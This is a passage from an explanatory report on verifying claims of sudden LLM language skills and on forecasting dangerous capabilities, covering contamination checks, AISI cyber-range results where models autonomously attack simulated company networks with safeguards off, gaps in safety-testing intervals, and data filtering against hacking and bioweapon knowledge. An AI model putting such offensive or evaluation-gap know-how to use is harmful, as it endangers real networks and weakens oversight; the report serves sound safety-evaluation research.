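The choice of axis also matters when scores are plotted against model size, as with PaLM's scores on the Bengali arithmetic problems. On a logarithmic axis, the three PaLM sizes are almost evenly spaced and the curve gets steeper, because the score rises by about 10 percentage points between the first two models and about 32 between the last two. On a linear axis, the curve flattens, from 0.19 percentage points per billion parameters between the first two models to 0.07 between the last two.

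## Checking a report step by step

A report of a sudden, untaught language skill can be checked in seven steps. The first makes the claim precise, the next three test the origin claim, and the last three test the shape claim. Some steps need only access to the model, while others need its training data or the money to train new models.

### Step 1: State the exact claim

The checker can do this step with only the report. They write down the model and version, the language, the skill, the test, the scores and everything in the prompt. For the origin claim, the checker also notes whether "not trained on" means no text in the language, no parallel text or no examples of the task. For the shape claim, the checker decides in advance how large a rise in score, and over what range of models or checkpoints, would count as abrupt.

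The wording of the claim determines what would refute it. One Bengali web page in the training data refutes "no Bengali text", but refuting "no parallel text" requires a text paired with its translation. If the report gives scores for only one finished model, steps 5 to 7 have to wait until someone tests other models.

### Step 2: Search the training data

The checker needs access to the training data or a searchable copy of it. Finding text in the language, translated pairs or examples of the task in that data can count against the claim, depending on how the claim is worded. Finding copies of the test items casts doubt on the score itself.

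Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. The search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024) instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can find them by repeatedly halving the part it has left to search. Infini-gram covers four open collections with 5 trillion tokens in total, so a search takes about 43 halvings.

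*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and made 46 terabytes searchable. Its index stores bytes instead of tokens, which could help with languages that have their own script. In the standard encoding, every Bengali letter takes three bytes, and the first two bytes are always one of two pairs. Counting those pairs would in principle count all the Bengali letters without a language identification program, but it would also count Assamese text, which uses the same script.

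To find leaked test items, Xu and colleagues cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated the share that occurred in the corpus. They called an item clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was 80% or more. They found that up to 40% of SQuAD, an English reading test, was contaminated in web crawls. Exact search misses slightly altered text, so a checker could also use *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which allows for replaced, added and missing words.

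*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, which takes an answer from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and highlights long, unusual passages that occur word for word in OLMo's 4.6 trillion training tokens. This takes about 4.5 seconds. The researchers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight corpora for 19 strings from their made-up languages and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They say that such checks make exposure much less likely but cannot rule it out. Few models allow a full search. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 give complete access to the data from every stage of training.

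#### If the training data are secret

An outsider can still turn off web search and ask the model to continue an obscure Bengali text. If it recites several lines word for word, it was almost certainly trained on a copy, which would make the claim that it saw "no Bengali text" in training false. Failure to recite the text proves little, because models memorise only part of their training data.

Membership tests estimate whether a particular text was in the training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. Shi and colleagues tried 18 of these tests on OLMo 2, a model for which they could look up the right answers. They measured the AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best tests reached 0.68, and the 15 that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58.

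Those figures come from texts that the researchers matched for features such as date, quality and vocabulary. Without this matching, the AUC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42. A checker who compares old Bengali articles with new ones may therefore detect a change of topic instead of membership in the training data. Near-copies are another problem because a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out.

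Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests would not solve the basic problem. To learn how often a test raises a false alarm, someone would have to retrain the model without the text, which an outsider cannot do. They accept recitation as evidence, and also canaries, random strings that a publisher adds to a text. Suppose that a publisher picks one of N possible strings at random and the model later ranks it among the k most probable. The chance of this happening without a leak is at most

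k ÷ N.

If a test contains a random nine-digit number, a model that has never seen the number has a 10 ÷ 10⁹ chance, or one in 100 million, of ranking it among the ten most likely. Anyone writing a new Bengali test could add such a number, but this would help detect leaks only into models trained afterward.

Other methods estimate a language's share of the data:

- Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had open-weight models write 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and counted the languages. For Llama 2, the rank correlation with the published shares was 0.77 to 0.80, but it fell to about 0.6 after fine-tuning. If output mirrored the data exactly, Bengali's 0.026% share of PaLM's data would produce about 26 texts. A language with a hundredth as much would probably produce none.
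- Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used tokenizers, which are often public even for closed models. Developers build most tokenizers by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, so the order of the merges reveals the mixture of languages. The method put GPT-4o's tokenizer data at 39% non-English. The model's own training data may differ.
- *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) uses the vectors that a model stores for its tokens. The Qwen3.8 model has 243 spare vectors that no text can ever use. A token whose vector resembles them probably occurred rarely or never in training.

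None of these methods can show that a language was completely absent.

### Step 3: Write new test items

A checker needs access to the model and help from a fluent speaker. The new test items should be as difficult as the old ones and stay offline. If the model's score falls much further on them than the scores of comparable models, part of its old score came from leaked test items. Claude's score fell slightly further than those of comparable models on the BBC sentences.

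If the model's output probabilities are available, the checker can also use the old items to test for a leak. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a method that compares the probability the model gives to the items in their published order and in shuffled orders. If the order carries no meaning, a model that never learned from the test has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the published order a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles. The method detected leaks in models with only 1.4 billion parameters and in test sets of only 1,000 items.

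*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied this order-based check to multilingual benchmarks and found signs of leaks in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The check would give false alarms on consecutive sentences from an article, because they have a natural order, and it could miss leaked items that appeared in a different order in the training data.

### Step 4: Retrain a small model without the suspect data

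This step requires the training data and enough computing power to train at least two small models. The checker trains the first on all the data and the second on the same data, but with the suspect text replaced by an equal amount of other text. If only the first model has the skill, the suspect text was probably the source, which counts against the origin claim. If neither model has the skill, as with Briakou and colleagues' smallest models and Bengali, the experiment provides no evidence about where the skill came from.

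A checker can also add known amounts of text instead of removing it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) did this with English–Arabic models of 360 million parameters. It inserted the material at random, so the actual number of exposures differed from the target by 24.3% when the target was 20 and by 3.2% when it was 1,000. Chance alone predicts differences of about 1 ÷ √20 ≈ 22% and 1 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 3.2%. It is therefore worth counting the exposures each model actually received, especially when the target is small.

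One pair of runs is also too few. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained small models on different mixtures of English, Dutch and Chinese, and found that a language's share of the data explained only about half of the variation in its scores before fine-tuning.

### Step 5: Rescore with partial credit and error bars

To rescore a test, a checker needs the model's answers or, better, the probabilities it assigned to the correct answers. If only exact-match scores are available, the checker can still convert them roughly.

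Take an invented example. Six models, each ten times as large as the one before, translate the same 200 phrases. Every correct answer is ten tokens long, and the exact-match scores are 0, 0, 1, 4, 35 and 60%. The skill seems to arrive with the fifth model. If token errors are independent, a model's success rate per token is

p = (exact-match score)^(1/10).

| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Exact match | Success per token | 95% range per token |
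|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | Unknown | 0 to 0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | Unknown | 0 to 0.66 |
| 3 | 2 | 1% | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.72 |
| 4 | 8 | 4% | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| 5 | 70 | 35% | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 6 | 120 | 60% | 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

The first two models could be as good as the third despite scoring zero. A model with a true score of 1.5% would get all 200 answers wrong about one time in 20, and a score of 1.5% corresponds to a success rate of 0.66 per token.

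Most of the jump disappears. The fourth model looked almost useless at 4%, but it gets 72% of the tokens right. The remaining step, from 72% to 90%, is twice the size of the one before it, and the ranges for the two scores do not overlap, so explaining it requires testing more models.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. In the extreme case, the fifth model might get 35% of its answers completely right and every token in the others wrong, which would make its success rate per token 0.35 instead of 0.90. A checker who has the answers should count the correct tokens directly. A checker who doesn't can partly test the assumption with shorter phrases. If errors are independent, the fourth model should get 20% of five-token answers right and the fifth 59%.

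### Step 6: Add model sizes, checkpoints and seeds

For a closed model, only the developer can do this. Outsiders can do it with open model families that include saved checkpoints, or by training small models themselves.

In the example, the developer could train models of three sizes between the fourth and fifth models, with several random seeds for each size. Average success rates of 0.77, 0.81 and 0.86 would count against the shape claim if the individual runs were close to those averages. If the runs split into groups near 0.72 and 0.90, with more of the larger models in the higher group, only the chance of learning the skill would be rising gradually. The evidence for the claim would be strongest if nearly every run below a certain size stayed near 0.72 and nearly every run above it reached 0.90. If a rise happens during training, extra checkpoints around it serve the same purpose.

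### Step 7: Predict the next model's score in advance

An outsider can predict a new model's score from published scores and model sizes, but must publish the prediction before anyone tests the model. An accurate prediction from a smooth curve counts against the claim that the skill appeared suddenly.

In the example, the error rate per token falls by about a quarter between the third and fourth models, from 0.37 to 0.28. Another fall of a quarter would give the fifth model an error rate of about 0.21 and an exact-match score of about 10%. Its actual score of 35% seems to be evidence of a jump.

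But the third model's rate depends on only two right answers. If the true success rates were at the ends of their ranges, 0.51 for the third model and 0.77 for the fourth, the same method would predict a score of roughly a third. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence. With 2,000 phrases, the ranges would be about a third as wide, and a failed prediction would be stronger evidence.

### What an outsider can establish about a closed model

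An outsider can refute an origin claim by getting the model to recite text, and can use new test items to show that a score was too high. If the developer has released several model sizes, an outsider can also rescore them and look for a jump. Only the developer can confirm that a language or its translations were absent, because that requires searching the training data. The developer also controls the checkpoints, the unreleased sizes and any repeat runs.

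*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed in how much usable Hausa and Fongbe text they produced. Different training data could fully explain the gap, but neither OpenAI nor Google publishes how much of each language it used, so outsiders can't test this explanation.

New laws have helped only a little. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026. The European Union also requires a summary, and the law firm Shoosmiths says the EU's template asks for the linguistic characteristics of the data. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. But in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) calls early compliance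 "broad and vague".

According to a Korean forum post, *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), Google's training data summaries for Gemini 3 and Gemma 4 list the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens and don't name any datasets. If that text included the same number of Bengali tokens as PaLM's training data, Bengali would make up at most 0.002% of it.

### From findings to verdicts

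The two claims need separate verdicts, although a leaked test can undermine both.

| Findings about the data | Findings about the scores | Origin claim | Shape claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the language | Only one finished model tested | False if it means "no text" | No evidence |
| Translated pairs, and a model retrained without them lacks the skill | Exact match jumps, but a graded score rises steadily | False | False for the skill itself, though its usefulness may have jumped |
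| Translated pairs, but a model retrained without them keeps the skill | Graded score jumps, with one run per size | "No parallel text" is false, but the pairs may not have been necessary | Undecided until there are more runs |
| Leaked test items, and the score collapses on new ones | Jump on the old items only | No skill to explain | Unsupported, since memorisation can explain the jump |
| Thorough search finds nothing, and new items confirm the skill | Graded score jumps between closely spaced sizes in nearly all runs | Well supported | Well supported |
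| Thorough search finds nothing, and new items confirm the skill | Added model sizes fill the gap | Well supported | False |
| Data secret, but the model recites long passages in the language | Exact match jumps, with few sizes tested | "No text" is false, other versions undecided | Undecided |
| Data secret, and membership tests find nothing | A smooth curve accurately predicted the new model's graded score | Undecided | Probably false |

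## Predicting when a dangerous capability will appear

Failing to predict that a model will translate Bengali does little harm, but with a skill such as hacking, companies and governments want a warning before any model has it. The language cases suggest they might not get one, because an all-or-nothing score can hide progress and testers can leave large gaps between the models they test. Better testing would fix both problems, but a skill that really does appear abruptly inside a model would be harder to predict.

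### The dispute over predictability

Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of arithmetic answers supports optimism about predicting dangerous capabilities. If a jump disappears under a graded score, a developer who tracks that score can anticipate the capability.

The pessimistic view is slightly older. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, argues that loss falls predictably as models grow, but that particular skills can't be predicted from it. One example is three-digit addition by GPT-3 models. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Smooth loss curves did not show when this improvement would happen. Rescoring doesn't fully answer this argument, because harm often depends on complete success.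 A hacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps in a data theft may get no data, although passwords stolen along the way can be harmful too.

The two sides are largely discussing different parts of a forecast. The first part predicts a graded score from model size or training compute, and the second predicts complete success from that score. Even if the first part is accurate, the second magnifies its small errors. For example, an attack of 32 independent steps succeeds 10% of the time if each step works 93% of the time, but 27% of the time if each step works 96% of the time.

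Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues described in 2024 in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They started with the probability that a model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write, then divided this by the total probability of the listed options, and finally gave credit only if the right option was the most probable. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, the relationship between scores and training compute became weaker at each stage.

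| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Two other options | Right option's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2% | 1% | 1% each | 40% | 1 |
| Larger | 4% | 5% | 1% each | 36% | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer twice as much probability as the smaller one does, but still gets the question wrong. A forecaster trying to predict its score would also have to predict how probable the wrong options become. Similarly, a model choosing its next command while hacking has to prefer a useful command to plausible mistakes, even though hacking isn't multiple choice.

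### Counting steps in a simulated attack

The best public evidence on hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines, and the model has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

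AISI did count the steps that models completed. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged 16 steps. The step counts show Mythos Preview getting further than a model that already got halfway, but someone who looked only at finished attacks would have seen a new skill.

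The difference in finished attacks could also be partly luck. If two equally good models had three successes between them in 20 attempts, one particular model would have all three about one time in ten.

Still, the average number of steps is a poor guide to when a model will finish. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that a model gets each one right with probability s, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

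s(1 − s³²) ÷ (1 − s).

An average of 16 corresponds to s ≈ 0.953, and a model that reliable would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its 10, which would happen by chance about one time in eleven. This weakly suggests that a few steps are much harder than the rest. So does a result in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, where the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

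A stall is hard to interpret because, as AISI points out, the model may not know how to carry out the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. Mythos Preview at first failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished two cyber ranges, The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no earlier model had finished Cooling Tower. A developer who tests only one version of each release could miss such an improvement.

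### The jump on the hardest range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a harder range called Zero Energy. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and lacks the weak route that designers planted there for models to find. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

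The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a technical fault ended its twelfth.

Two of the test conditions made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords but started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. Also, no security team was watching the network, so a model could try things that might have given it away in a real company.

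If all three models started with the same extra access, the error cannot by itself explain why two succeeded and one failed, but it may have affected which models succeeded. If the Astra models had started outside the network, they might have succeeded only some of the time, and the improvement would have looked less abrupt. The lack of defenders matters more for judging what the models could do to a real company than for explaining the difference between them.

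Time limits can also make a gradual improvement look like a jump. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Both Astra models had perfect scores, but GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half the time. If GPT-5.6 Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same factor of 2.8, its median solve would take about 118 hours, and a shorter test would record mostly failures. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol would ever have succeeded, but recording time to completion gives a graded measure of progress that counting finished attacks doesn't.

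Other tests of the same models show a large improvement that did not start from zero. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of problems. One set, FrontierCyber, includes finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two of the sets.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
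| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard problems than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not mean much for models. But it clearly had some of the skills that the Zero Energy range requires, even though it was at the bottom of that range. On another range, The Last Ones, it had posted the best result in AISI's comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder.

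There may still have been an abrupt change. AISI says that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. To find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close, testers would need to measure partial progress. Thesis9 reports solves, times and costs, but not partial progress. Without a planted route, testers have no ready-made list of steps, but they could record events that most routes would include, such as obtaining a first password or taking control of a server.

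### Forecasting methods and their record

AISI also follows a trend over time. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of short hacking problems, then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time horizon was 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, a horizon of h₀ grows after t months to

h₀ × 2^(t ÷ d).

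In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months, or growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any one model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This means no single past model determined the trend, but the next model can still depart from it. AISI now has difficulty measuring how far Mythos Preview departed from the trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

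#### Extrapolating from small models

A developer can make a more direct forecast by training small models first. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023, OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. With C as the training compute, it fitted the formula

average of −log(success rate) = α × C^(−k),

where α and k are constants. The prediction was accurate, but OpenAI included only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method cannot handle a skill that small models never show. Those are the skills for which a warning would be most useful.

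Other methods predict the loss from compute and then the skill from the loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* warns that the relationship between loss and skill can break down completely when a test differs from the training data. A test of hacking a new kind of network could differ in this way.

#### Measuring very low success rates

A score of zero often means only that the model was given too few attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, published in 2023, Hu, Liu and colleagues let a model keep trying until it had succeeded a set number of times, then estimated its success rate by dividing successes by attempts. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts scores 0.05% instead of zero, and the researchers can fit a curve to such scores. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they predicted its programming score to within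 0.05%.

This works well for short programs that software can check in seconds, but cyber ranges are much more expensive. An attempt with Opus 4.6 at AISI's usual limit of 100 million tokens cost about $85. At that price, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would cost about $85,000 per success.

Testers can save money by starting some attempts partway through. If an attack has nine milestones and the model gets from each one to the next 46% of the time, it completes the whole attack about once in 1,000 attempts (0.46⁹ ≈ 0.001). Twenty attempts from each of the nine starting points would give a rough estimate of that rate. But *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) found that this approach underestimates success on many tasks, which can make a model seem safer than it is. This may happen, for instance, when a model finds a route that skips a milestone.

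#### Fine-tuning small models

Fine-tuning can make a skill appear in a smaller model than it otherwise would. Snell, Wallace and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned models of several sizes on different amounts of task data and recorded how large a model had to be before it beat guessing. More data lowered that size. They then fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it to almost no task data, to predict how large an ordinary model must be to beat guessing with only a few examples in the prompt.

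They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute as the largest model they had used. That is a short range, but the method worked even though the small models all scored no better than guessing without fine-tuning. Applying it to hacking would require many examples of successful attacks, and the fine-tuned models could themselves be dangerous. A developer also could not be sure how much of the skill came from the fine-tuning and how much the model already had.

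#### Allowing for luck

All these methods assume that two training runs of the same size would end up with about the same skills. Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast should instead predict two things, the chance that a run learns the skill and the score it reaches if it does. With P as the chance of learning,

expected score = P × (score if learned) + (1 − P) × (score if not learned).

The average score across runs can fall as models get larger, even while the successful runs keep improving. This happened over part of the size range when small models learned to count. Someone who followed only the average might have concluded that larger models were losing the skill.

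The training data can change these chances as much as size does. Zhao and colleagues retrained partly reset Qwen models of the same size on data with different shares of multiple-choice questions. With 5%, most copies scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. A forecast based on size alone would therefore miss a jump caused by a change in the data between two releases.

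A dangerous skill can appear without new training data about that skill. In The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI describes hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. Developers who want early warning would have to track those general skills as well as the amount of hacking material in the training data.

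### Test intervals and safety margins

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model comes close to having them. Early versions spaced tests by a set multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. The last column of the table applies these intervals to PaLM. The largest PaLM model used 8.7 times as much compute as the middle one and scored 46% on Bengali arithmetic, compared with 13.6% for the middle one.

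| Framework | Test after compute grows by | Other reason to test | Extra tests between PaLM's two largest sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | A major advance in algorithms | 3 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | Six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 1 |

Three extra scores could have shown whether the rise was steady. One would have narrowed the gap without settling the question.

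The frameworks also need a margin, because a model can become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a test each time effective compute grew fourfold, and aimed to set the warning level at one-sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected the danger. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its compute could quadruple before the next and still be only two-thirds of the dangerous amount. Snell and colleagues' method could be useful here because its best forecasts reached about one testing interval ahead.

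This arithmetic depends on a test that can detect a model with a sixth of the necessary compute. If the test is a cyber range scored by the number of finished attacks, such a model may score zero, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the margin gives no warning. The margin also has to allow for weaknesses in the testing. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better prompts or more tokens might produce better results.

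Later versions of the frameworks rely less on fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped them. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions use "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which should be low enough to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next round of tests. The company says it may test more often or lower the threshold if progress speeds up. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, calls for risk reports every three to six months. These rules leave more to the developer's judgement, and outsiders can't easily calculate whether the margin is large enough.

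OpenAI's tests detected the Astra jump before release. In August 2026, a month after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating.

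That warning came in time for a decision about release, but too late for a decision about whether to train the model, which already existed. The delay matters because OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against Critical capabilities during development, before any release. Reports every three to six months could also miss a change between July and August, unless each new model triggers its own tests.

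A jump between two releases is easier to catch if the warning threshold is set at partial success. A developer could set it at half the steps of The Last Ones, for example, or at one success in 100 attempts, and test several checkpoints during training. Starting some tests with the model already inside the network would also help, because a model that can take over a network from the inside may soon learn to break in from the outside. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in the next version of Zero Energy, starting some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

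## Dangerous skills after data removal, and in other languages

Developers can also try to prevent a dangerous skill by removing the training data that teaches it. GPT-2 is a discouraging precedent, because it learned some French from the small amount left after OpenAI removed foreign-language pages. Newer experiments suggest that removal works fairly well for specific facts but less well for a broad skill such as hacking.

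### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it after pretraining. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

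It then compared the released model with a version trained without removing the data. In the test, a model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. It gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, including that of the predecessor, Kimi K3. The last column shows the estimated success rate of a single attempt, assuming that K3 also had three attempts, that attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard.

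| Model | Tasks solved | Estimated success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 43% |

The removal lowered the share of tasks solved within three attempts by 9.5 percentage points, a sixth of the improvement over K3, and doubled the share left unsolved from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts understates the effect, because a model can fail twice and still get full credit. By the estimate for single attempts, the removal cancelled more than a quarter of the improvement. The released model was still far better at hacking than K3.

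Moonshot may have removed the material too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, which implies that the company did not repeat K3's pretraining. Anything K3 learned about hacking during pretraining would then have been available to K3.1 Pro. The general programming tasks could also have improved the model's hacking, since an attack is a program. Moonshot's comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

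Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but the training mix did contain security tasks. Like Google's statement that it had not trained PaLM to translate, the remark is about what the training was intended to do, not what the data contained.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot aims not to release open weights that advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. The company says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because closed models are better at hacking. Moonshot also reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher than K3.1 Pro, at 85.7%. Because this standard is relative to other models, it allows open models to become more dangerous as closed ones do, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

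### Removing biology and medicine from pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested earlier removal on smaller models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from learning biology related to biological weapons. They used fairly harmless knowledge from the same fields as a stand-in for hazardous information.

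Their filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from scientific documents on these subjects. The strict version discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but for the last 50 billion tokens, a second program checked the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

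The usual test of this knowledge has four choices per question, but always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models answered correctly from the choices alone. They also prepared a cloze version, on which models trained on the filtered data did no better than guessing. These models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

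The knowledge was also harder to restore. Developers more often try to suppress a skill after pretraining, but a few hundred steps of further training on the unwanted subject usually restore it. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of such training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this takes little computing. They think good training material would be a bigger obstacle, since the benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

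A filtered model can still use facts that it reads in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Gemini likewise translated Kalamang much better when its prompt included a grammar book. Filtering removes facts from a model but not the reading skills needed to use them, so it offers little protection if the model can look the facts up.

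#### Larger models and smaller traces

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite the French that GPT-2 learned from stray text as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a few medical sentences in a news story might also teach a model something. Alec Radford was also first author on the GPT-2 paper.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In the most effective version, the researchers replaced these with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict them. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, leaving the largest model level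 with an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power. Models trained with either filter scored close to guessing on two medical exams and did not get noticeably worse at subjects far from medicine.

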